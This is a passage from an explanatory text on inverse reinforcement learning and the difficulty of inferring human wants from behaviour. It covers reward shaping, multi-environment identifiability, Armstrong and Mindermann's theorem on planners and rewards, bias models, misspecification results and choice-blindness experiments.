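Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, multiplied by the same power of *g*, so they cancel. Only the potential of the starting place remains, and the agent can't change where it starts. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the potential as a credit subtracted from the total for every route from a given place, which leaves the ranking of the routes unchanged. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives the converse, that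 apart from rescaling, no other change to the rewards for individual steps is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour whatever the environment and the original rewards.

One morning the stall moves to the right-hand street, and the left turn now leads to an empty square. Someone who wants fruit turns right, but the left-turn model, which fitted their behaviour perfectly until then, still predicts a left turn. If the person can walk back from the square, the model predicts that they will pace between the square and the junction, collecting 9 for each left turn.

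If the observer had attached the 9 to *arriving at the stall*, the reward would have moved with the stall and the model would have predicted correctly. The 1999 theorem covers this kind of shaping, which is harmless in every environment. But as long as the stall stood on the left, turning left and arriving at the stall always happened together, so the observer could not tell from any record of the person's walks which of them earned the reward. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic forecasting in 1976, pointing out that people's decision rules change when a government changes the conditions they live under.

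The two models also have different implications for the person's welfare. If the stall closed for good, the person would lose 9 according to the fruit model and nothing according to the left-turn model. Economists infer preferences partly to judge whether a policy would leave people better off, and Rawat and Rust explain that economists can't judge this from a summary of behaviour.

### The log-policy reward

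An observer can also produce a perfectly fitting reward function without thinking about fruit or streets at all. They simply set the reward for each action according to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{b}\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in situation *s*, and *b* is the reliability from the noisy-choice rule. When *b* is 1, the rule exponentiates each reward, which gives back the original probability, and these probabilities already sum to 1. The future doesn't affect the choice because every situation has the same future value under this reward function, ln 1 = 0.

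In the kitchen, this gives −0.22 for crisps and −1.61 for the apple, the same gap of 1.39 as before. That is a sensible answer because each choice is over in one step. At the junction, it is useless for predicting anything new. Someone who turns left 99 times in 100 gets −0.01 for turning left and −4.61 for turning right. This reward function only restates the policy, so the model predicts that the person will turn left 99 per cent of the time wherever the stall goes.

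Cao and colleagues prove that every reward function that fits a noisy agent of this kind is the log-policy reward plus some shaping:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{b}\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - g\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

The observer is free to choose *v*(*s*), the total value the agent expects from *s* onwards. If there are ten places with four possible actions in each, the reward function contains 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each place must sum to 1. This leaves one free number per place, which is *v*(*s*). Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning fill this gap by tacitly assuming that the agent cares only about the present step.

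An agent that never makes mistakes reveals even less. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that such an agent's policy determines only which actions are best. A noisy agent's mistakes also indicate how much worse the alternatives are, since it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. But an observer can use this extra information only with a correct model of how the agent makes mistakes.

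### Watching the agent somewhere else

Once the stall has moved, the observer can watch again and learn what the old walks couldn't show. Suppose each walk ends at the stall or the square, and *b* is 1. With the stall on the left, the person turns left on 95 per cent of days. With the stall on the right, they turn left on 10 per cent. Let *L* be how much more they like turning left than turning right, and *F* how much more they value reaching the stall than reaching the square. The noisy-choice rule then gives

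$$\ln\frac{95}{5} = 2.94 = L + 0.9F \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{10}{90} = -2.20 = L - 0.9F$$

Adding the equations gives *L* = 0.37, and subtracting them gives *F* = 2.86. The person has a slight preference for left turns and a much stronger one for the stall. With only one of the arrangements, the observer would have had one equation with two unknowns.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that policies from two environments determine the reward function up to an added constant, as long as the agent's actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. Widening the pavement, for example, wouldn't help, because each turn would still lead to the same place. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails if shaping can change the rewards in the same way in both environments, because the original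 and shaped reward functions then both fit the agent's policies.

The method also requires the reward function to stay the same while the environment changes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes that two experts in different environments share a reward function. This is a substantial assumption to make about people. Steiner's fruit eater may have wanted tasty food all along, or the Doritos may have changed what the eater wants. An observer who takes the second possibility seriously can't combine the two equations.

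Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice of environments matters. They gave each method 100 demonstrations by a noisily rational agent, drawn from a set of ten small artificial worlds. In some sets the worlds differed from each other about equally, while in others some pairs were much more alike than the rest. Each method's score was the furthest it fell short of the agent's own performance in any of 1,000 worlds it had never seen, so lower scores are better.

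| What the method learned from | Evenly different worlds | Unevenly different worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred rewards, most informative worlds | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Inferred rewards, every world in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inferred rewards, one world only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied behaviour, one world only | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Inferring wants from a single world did worse than copying behaviour. That is strong evidence, at least in these simulations, that the ambiguity matters in practice and that inferring wants helps only when the observer has seen the agent act in enough different worlds.

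In a second test, the agent walked through mazes with three goals. By choosing the most informative mazes, the algorithm learned as much from 20 demonstrations as from 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The agent then wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the ordinary squares equally. But more demonstrations can't reveal a part of the reward function that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour in any available world.

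Seeing someone with different people can help an observer infer their wants, just as seeing them in a second environment can. Someone who turns left with a friend who loves fruit may want fruit or may want to please the friend. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model each person's reward as their own wants plus some multiple of the average of everyone else's. They prove that watching people in sufficiently different groups can separate the two parts, assuming that the members of a group know each other's wants and that each person is equally altruistic towards everyone. In the example, it would help to see the same person with a friend who hates fruit.

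### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Often an observer doesn't need the exact reward function. Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Before the stall moves, an assistant using either the fruit model or the left-turn model goes left, so it runs the errand correctly. More generally, an observer who knows the agent's whole policy can tell what the agent will do and which actions are best for it, as long as the environment stays the same.

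Observed behaviour doesn't support predictions about places the agent has never visited, even when nothing else changes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour in a fixed environment leaves the rewards in those places undetermined, in addition to any ambiguity from shaping. Behaviour also doesn't support predictions about individual outcomes that the agent has so far been offered only in a fixed mix. Suppose a stall sells mangoes that turn out to be ripe half the time, and a person's visits show that a mango is worth 5 to them on average. They may value a ripe mango at 10 and an unripe one at 0, or the reverse. If another stall sells only ripe mangoes, the observer can't tell whether the person will hurry there or stay away.

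Skalse and colleagues show more generally that, if rewards can depend on an action's outcome, a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly can have any expected value wherever the new environment changes the probabilities of outcomes. This is a worst case. Most observers would assume that people prefer ripe mangoes and would usually be right, but they would be relying on what they know about people in general, not on this person's visits.

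### Beliefs and desires together

So far the observer has known what the agent believes, because the agent had a correct map of the town. Now suppose that the stall moves about and the person has to guess where it is. Let *p* be the probability they give to its being on the left, and *u* the value they place on reaching it, with the empty square worth nothing. Leaving out the discount, turning left is worth *pu* and turning right (1 − *p*)*u*, so the advantage of turning left is

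$$pu - (1-p)u = (2p-1)u$$

| Believed chance that the stall is on the left | Value of reaching the stall | Advantage of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 (likes fruit) | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| 60% | 40 (loves fruit) | 0.2 × 40 = 8 |
| 10% | −10 (wants to avoid the stallholder) | −0.8 × −10 = 8 |

All three people turn left equally often, even if they make random slips. The person in the last row is trying to get away from the stall and expects to find it on the right.

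So the ambiguity in the example of Sam's mouthful of wasabi remains even when the observer knows a rational agent's whole policy. Levine explains that, without further assumptions, an observer can't even in principle recover both the agent's goal and its beliefs from its behaviour.

An observer who knows either an agent's wants or its beliefs can sometimes infer the other. Suppose they know that reaching the stall is worth 10 to the person, and they offer a rising payment for turning right. If the person switches when the payment is worth 8, then (2*p* − 1) × 10 = 8, so *p* is 0.9. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that extends this method. If an agent with known goals keeps choosing well as an experimenter changes its surroundings, the experimenter can infer its beliefs about what causes what from the points at which it switches actions. With people, though,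 the observer is usually trying to find out the goals.

### Limits on predicting a known goal

An observer who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes the observer's task much easier by assuming that the agent always takes the action it expects to be best, that the observer can see how well each outcome serves the agent's goal, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.

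In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and its goal is for the treatment to work. A works for 60 per cent of patients and B for 40 per cent. Two in five patients have blood pressure at a certain level, and among them A always works and B works for half. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. The AI will choose A if it believes that A would work for 80 per cent of these patients and B for 20 per cent, but it will choose B if it believes that A would work for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent. Both beliefs fit all the data, because they differ only about patients whom nobody has yet seen at that blood pressure.

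The data do narrow the possibilities. In the AI's view, the difference between A's success rate and B's could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, where without data it could have been anything from −1 to 1. The observer can rule out B only if A comes out ahead under every belief that fits. If *q* is the share of patients who already have the relevant blood pressure, and the success rates among them stay the same, A's advantage in the worst case is

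$$q \times 1 + q \times 0.5 - 1 = 1.5q - 1$$

This is positive once *q* exceeds two-thirds. So an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in a new situation fairly safely if the agent has already met the situation's main features often enough.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that data from more environments tighten these limits. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, the observer can rule nothing out. The limits also loosen when the observer sees only a stand-in for the agent's goal. Suppose that when the visible measure shows success, the AI's hidden measure does too at least 90 per cent of the time. The possible difference between A and B then runs from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, it again runs from −1 to 1. Clicks and purchases are stand-ins of this kind for what people want, and observers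 who rely on them usually don't know how often the two match.

### Agents that are still learning

All these results assume that the agent already knows which actions suit it. People often have to find out, like a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a learner, assuming only that the learner's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero over time.

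In general, the observer can learn only the agent's favourite action in each situation. The proof uses an agent that takes the same action every time. That agent may value this action at 1 and all the others at 0, or it may value them all equally, and it has no regret in either case. Similarly, someone who has watched only thrillers for years might love them, or might enjoy any film just as much. The difference hardly matters for recommending the next film, since suggesting the previous choice again does almost as well as the viewer, but it matters a great deal when there are no thrillers left to recommend.

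An observer can recover much of the missing information under a stronger assumption. Suppose the learner's estimates of its rewards approach the true ones, and it always chooses by the noisy-choice rule with a fixed and known *b*. It then keeps sampling the less attractive options, and how often it does so shows how much less it likes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who just counts the choices will, on average, approach the true rewards, apart from an added constant. They acknowledge that the noisy-choice rule is a poor model of people's limited minds, because following it exactly would require a perfect estimate of the value of every option.

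## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

The person in the kitchen says they want to eat better and then takes the crisps. The crisps could be what they want or a mistake, depending on how they choose. The observer in the last section knew that the agents planned correctly and made mistakes only at random, but no observer knows how people choose.

In 2015 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the "easy goal inference problem", in which an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to produce some sensible, approximate account of what the person wants. Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress even on this problem.

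To do more than imitate a person, an AI has to know which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard. A model of the person's mistakes provides this, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". A crude error model is good enough for a narrow task. Someone driving across town, for example, almost certainly wants to arrive, so their wrong turns are mistakes. But nobody has an error model good enough for designing a city or running a company. Asking what the human brain is optimising is unlikely to help, because the likeliest principled answer is something like reproductive success, which few people want an assistant to pursue for them.

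### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour cannot separate an agent's wants from its mistakes without further assumptions. In their notation, a planner *p* and a reward function *R* are compatible with the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π.

To prove this, let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = π for any *R* the observer picks.

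So the policy rules out no reward function at all. Watching for longer doesn't help, and neither does watching somewhere else, because π already includes what the person would do in every situation. A rational agent's ambiguity was milder, since a well-chosen second environment removed most of it. An observer who reasons by probabilities runs into the same obstacle. To work out how strongly a policy supports a reward function, they have to calculate

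$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and this requires *P*(*p*), the probability of each planner before the observer has seen any behaviour.

An AI might still hope to find a course of action that is tolerable whichever reward function is right. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a limit on this from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The *regret* of a policy is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that this one earns. If nothing is known about the reward function, then for any policy π that the AI follows,

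$$\max_{R}\, \text{Regret}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi', R}\, \text{Regret}(\pi', R)$$

An example with two snacks shows where the half comes from. Suppose every reward lies between −1 and 1, and the AI serves crisps with probability *q* and an apple otherwise. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when the AI serves a food worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If the apple is worth 1 and the crisps are worth −1, the AI's average regret is 2*q*. If the values are reversed, it is 2(1 − *q*). The larger of these is never below 1, and it equals 1 when *q* = 1/2, so the AI can halve the worst case by tossing a coin but can't reduce it further.

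### Four accounts of one evening

Suppose the person takes crisps tonight but orders an apple when choosing a week ahead, as many of the office workers in Amsterdam did. Each pair in the table produces both choices.

| Planner | Reward function | Mistakes | What an AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: takes crisps tonight and orders the apple, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | None | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
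| Greedy: does whatever has the highest reward right now | 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | None | Help the person go on exactly as they are |
| Anti-greedy: does whatever has the lowest reward right now | −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Every choice | Hide the crisps and cancel the apple |
| Weak self-control: counts later effects at half their value | Apple 225, crisps 200 | Tonight's crisps | Keep the apple order and keep crisps out of the house |

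The totals and the planner in the last row come from Read and van Leeuwen's arithmetical example, in which the same halving leads someone to choose junk food on the spot but fruit a week ahead.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three pairs degenerate. Few people would accept any of them as a description of a friend. The change of mind between the order and the evening, which looks like good evidence of weak self-control, fits the greedy pair just as well, because that pair's reward is for ordering an apple on one occasion and taking crisps on the other.

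In many sciences a tie like this would be harmless. Armstrong makes the comparison in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever favour either theory over the other, but an engineer calculating a satellite's orbit can use whichever they like. An AI's designers can't be so relaxed about the four pairs, because the AI will act on the reward function itself, the part that no prediction depends on. (Armstrong notes that physics has an exception of the same kind. Someone who cared about the welfare of angels would have to decide whether there were any.)

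A commenter on the post gave a less artificial example. An AI might infer that someone who drinks coffee every day would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, it might infer that people want heroin, since those who try it go on to seek it, and that everyone else is making a mistake by not trying it. Both conclusions fit what people do, but most people would accept only the one about coffee.

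### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists reject the angels using Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest adequate theory is preferable. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the razor doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Suppose the shortest program for the person's policy is a million characters long. A programmer can turn any compatible pair into a program for the policy by adding one short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than a million characters, because adding that instruction would then give a shorter program for the policy. A programmer can also build each degenerate pair by adding a few lines to the policy's program. For the greedy pair, these lines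 define a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a planner that picks the action with the largest reward. All three degenerate pairs are therefore within a few lines of the shortest possible pair.

A second argument covers sensible pairs as well. For any planner *p*, define its negative by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. Reversing the weak self-control pair gives someone who would rather have the crisps than the apple, and whose planning is so perverse that they order the apple a week ahead. This costs two minus signs. A preference for short programs therefore can't distinguish a want from its exact opposite.

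Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language that can express such steps briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason they give is that it has to specify how far each of a person's choices falls short of the best one, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another is that judgements of rationality vary. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would then contain facts about whoever is judging, which nobody could find in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple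 rule without agreeing on one.

If the conjecture is true, the razor favours the degenerate pairs. Even if it is false, the sensible pair only ties with them, so an observer who relies on simplicity still has no reason to choose it.

The observer therefore cannot learn from behaviour alone what counts as a want or a mistake, and has to make a *normative assumption* about it. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions.

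### Testing the argument

Program length depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the weak self-control pair, which would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they admit that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. Even if such a language were allowed, it would be of little help to the observer, because its inventor has to know which pair is right before writing it, and so builds the normative assumption into the language.

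Program length also ignores running time, but a prior that penalised long computations would not exclude every degenerate pair. The indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner is slow because it checks every available action against the policy to find the one with the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a version that inspects the code of the reward function, finds the policy inside and runs it. Others have proposed that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

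One conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft complained that it made strong claims about people without any testing. This doesn't affect the theorem, which is about what would remain open after any amount of testing, but it has some force against the conjecture. Another reviewer pointed out that the regret bound wasn't new, and that the draft assumed without justification that the sensible pair stays complex even for someone who knows the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's reply on complexity convinced this reviewer, who raised the paper's score.

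It is also unclear what would make a decomposition *true*. The paper's abstract refers to "the true decomposition", but its argument about complexity concerns a "reasonable" one, defined as compatible with human judgements about rationality. If Steiner is right that there is no Real Wanting, there is nothing to find beyond those judgements, and the theorem means that an AI has to get them from people. *The Specification Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that if some values are incommensurable, as Isaiah Berlin thought, so that no common scale ranks them, then a true utility function doesn't exist. In that case, even an AI that is unsure which utility function a person has would be wrong to assume that they have one.

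A realist needs some fact that makes one pair correct, and Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the agent's inner workings could supply it. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. She might want money and call because her cards will probably win, or she might want to flatter Bob and call because his confident manner suggests that she will probably lose. These are different programs with the same output on this hand, and an observer who could read Alice's program could tell which it was. But the observer would have to be sure that the variable labelled "probability of winning" really represented that.

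### Building in known biases

Many researchers respond by choosing normative assumptions explicitly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* steps away is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. With *k* = 1 and steps of a day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55. But $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44, beats $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. Someone who discounts this way will plan to wait for the $110, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

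In one example, a simulated walker takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the same shop was closer, so a walker who wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone there. Under the model, this walker therefore either moves very erratically or set out for the café and gave in to temptation. A second walker avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the café, which makes sense for someone who foresees the temptation.

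In the final test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is close to an even split and only weak evidence that people share the model's conclusion. But it does show that many people don't assume that what someone chooses most often is what they want most.

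Knowing a person's bias can even make their preferences easier to infer than a rational agent's. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who could reach one of two rewards by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they value more, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer.

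An observer who assumes the wrong bias, or none, can badly misjudge what an agent wants. In an example from Jacob Steinhardt and Evans, someone has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. A rational agent with this deadline would do the work on the first day or never. After six days, an observer who assumes the writer is rational apart from random noise is therefore very confident that the writer doesn't care about the paper. When the writer finally finishes it, the observer attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly the initial estimate. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the writer doesn't care.

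### Learning the planner from data

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, an observer might prefer to learn the planner as well. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this by training a neural network to learn how simulated people planned as they searched small grids for rewards. Some of these people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type also had a noisy version.

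The researchers assumed that each person planned in the same way on every grid. They point out that this isn't enough, because the network could still model a perfect planner as seeking the worst outcome under the opposite reward function. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows what the person wanted on some of the grids or that the person is close to rational. To build in near-rationality, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust to the data.

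These results are for simulated people who did plan perfectly. "Reward recovered" is how much of the available reward an AI would collect for the person by acting on the inferred reward function. "Moves predicted" is how often the method predicted the person's next move after the researchers had rearranged the walls.

| Method | Reward recovered | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning procedure, not learned | 98.1% | 25.7% |
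| Learned planner, with known rewards on some grids | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, starting near rational | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted best was nearly useless for finding out what the person wanted. Many squares have several equally good moves, which lowers all the prediction scores and may partly explain why the exact procedure scored low. The experiment still illustrates the theorem. Without a normative assumption, the network found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour very well, but the reward function was wrong.

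Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. Across all twelve kinds of simulated people, the learned planner with known rewards recovered 89.5 per cent of the available reward on average. The same network recovered 79.7 per cent when trained to assume noisy rationality and 67.0 per cent when trained to assume perfect planning. The exact procedure did extremely well with the perfect planner but recovered only 8.7 per cent with its noisy version.

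Known rewards are easy to find in a game. Rawat and Rust describe researchers who treat a tennis server as earning 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which helps them infer what the server believes. But someone has to decide that the player wants to win, and people agree much less often about what someone in a kitchen wants. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way everywhere, which is also a strong assumption, since the same person can make sensible decisions about money and poor ones about snacks.

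An observer could also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies confirmation bias, in which people learn more from feedback that agrees with them, and points out that a biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in another whose rewards have a different scale. For instance, someone who gives good experiences of a new snack double weight behaves like an unbiased person who enjoys the good ones twice as much. An experimenter may be able to tell these two apart by changing the feedback. This works because the experimenter considers only a few kinds of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds, because their policy already includes the response to every intervention.

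### When the error model is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort the inferred wants. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the standard models tolerate. If an observer assumes perfect planning, any error in that assumption can make the inferred wants wrong. An observer who assumes the noisy-choice rule will still identify the best action in each situation, as long as the person takes it more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. But that observer will rank all of the person's possible policies correctly only if the rule is wrong about nothing except the reliability, *b*.

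An observer can identify the best action from behaviour by assuming that the person takes it more often than the alternatives. This is reasonable for a competent driver. But for a person choosing a snack in the kitchen, it assumes what the observer is trying to find out, because the snack the person takes more often may be the mistake.

The noisy-choice rule is much less robust to a mistake about how the person discounts the future. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1. They proved that if the observer gets the discount factor even slightly wrong, the error in the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead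 to.

The walk to the fruit stall from the last section shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when the real one is 0.91. Potential shaping doesn't affect the fit, so the observer may have settled on a reward function that gives the stall a potential of 10,000. At 0.90, this function adds 9,000 for turning towards the stall and subtracts 10,000 for leaving it one step later, which is discounted to 9,000, so the two cancel. At 0.91, the discounted penalty is 9,100. An AI planning with this reward function and the correct discount factor would count every visit to the stall as a loss of 100, far more than the fruit is worth, and would steer the person away from it.

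This is a worst case, and an observer who avoided enormous potentials would escape it. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small biases chosen by an adversary can produce arbitrarily large errors. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. If those assumptions hold, improving the human model steadily improves the inference. Skalse and Abate object that this result requires a single reward function that fits the data best, which most real problems lack. They accept that restricting the possible reward functions in advance could avoid some of their own negative results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

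An observer can make an error of this kind and still predict behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which this person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of their actions. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal, it may predict fewer than the worse explanation does.

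One cautious response is to keep every reward function that fits the behaviour instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, who may fall short to different degrees, and keeps the reward functions consistent with all of them. This avoids committing to one detailed model of error. But the demonstrators' behaviour narrows the set only if there is some limit on how badly they do, and that limit is again a normative assumption.

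### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives a formula for how one value generates another. The value of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value *r*(*o*) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Suppose someone gets a flu jab. Catching flu would lower their utility by 10, and they believe the jab cuts the risk from 20 to 5 per cent. Being vaccinated then raises their expected utility by 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, even if they get nothing from the jab itself. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might attribute the choice to a reward for vaccination rather than a desire to avoid flu.

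Such links could give an observer some reason to count the crisps as a mistake, but only if the observer has identified the person's other values correctly. An observer who assumed the opposite of each value, and a matching planner, could reverse the whole structure consistently.

De Font-Reaulx also asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they value smoking because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health, and would stop if they knew better. An observer might know all of this, including how the person's values depend on one another, and still have to decide whether the AI should help.

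## Asking people what they want and looking inside the head

An observer who can't tell from the snacks what someone wants could ask, but the answer is only more behaviour. What Armstrong and Mindermann call a policy covers everything a person does, speech included, so their theorem applies to answers too. An answer helps only if the observer assumes that people usually know what they want and say so. Brain activity is a different kind of evidence, because it can differ between people who behave identically.

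### What people say about their choices

The customer who asked for baked beans had to name a number they had never had in mind. Dennett thinks people meet demands like this so often that they stop noticing them. They can then start to think of their desires as sentences stored in the head, which they just read out when asked. If he is right, someone who says "I want to eat better" may be putting something vaguer into definite words, such as feeling slightly sick after the last packet. An assistant that took the sentence literally could draw up a diet the person never wanted.

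People can also be wrong about why they chose something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed what people say about their own mental processes and proposed that people lack introspective access to those processes. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) describes the review as perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but calls its legacy mixed because no research programme had continued the work. The older studies could sometimes show that a group's explanations didn't match its choices, but not which members had got their own reasons wrong.

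In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. The similarity of the two faces made no difference.

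The researchers call this *choice blindness*. People gave explanations for choices they hadn't made that were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for choices they had made. Some explanations can't have been true, such as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said it was because of her dark hair. Others fit the original choice instead, such as when someone holding a picture of a solemn face said they had chosen her because she smiled. Johansson and colleagues mention the radical interpretation that people normally make up their reasons, even for choices they really made.

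But people can notice a swap without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two experiments with 64 people, using a computer instead of sleight of hand. In one, 41 people chose between colour photographs and later saw the wrong photograph eight times. They objected on the spot to 56 per cent of the swaps. When the experimenters then explained the trick and asked which trials it had affected, people picked out 84 per cent of the swaps and rarely picked trials without one. The ten people who had never objected remembered the swaps as well as everyone else, and nine of them said they had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened at the swapped pictures, whether or not they objected.

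This doesn't show what the people in 2005 noticed. The computer version gave people five seconds to look before they had to speak, and more swaps that could make them suspicious. With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original, people never identified 26 per cent of the swaps, during the experiment or afterwards. Still, the result with the photographs held from the first swap. Ten of the 41 people objected to it, and 31 later remembered it. This is good evidence that the original figures greatly exaggerate how often people lose track of their own choices.

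It gives less reason to trust their explanations. Eight of the ten people who never objected said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. An observer should therefore trust "I picked the other one" more than "I picked her for her smile". Dietrich and List would ask the polite guest why they took the medium apple, but the guest may well give a convincing reason whether or not it is the real one.

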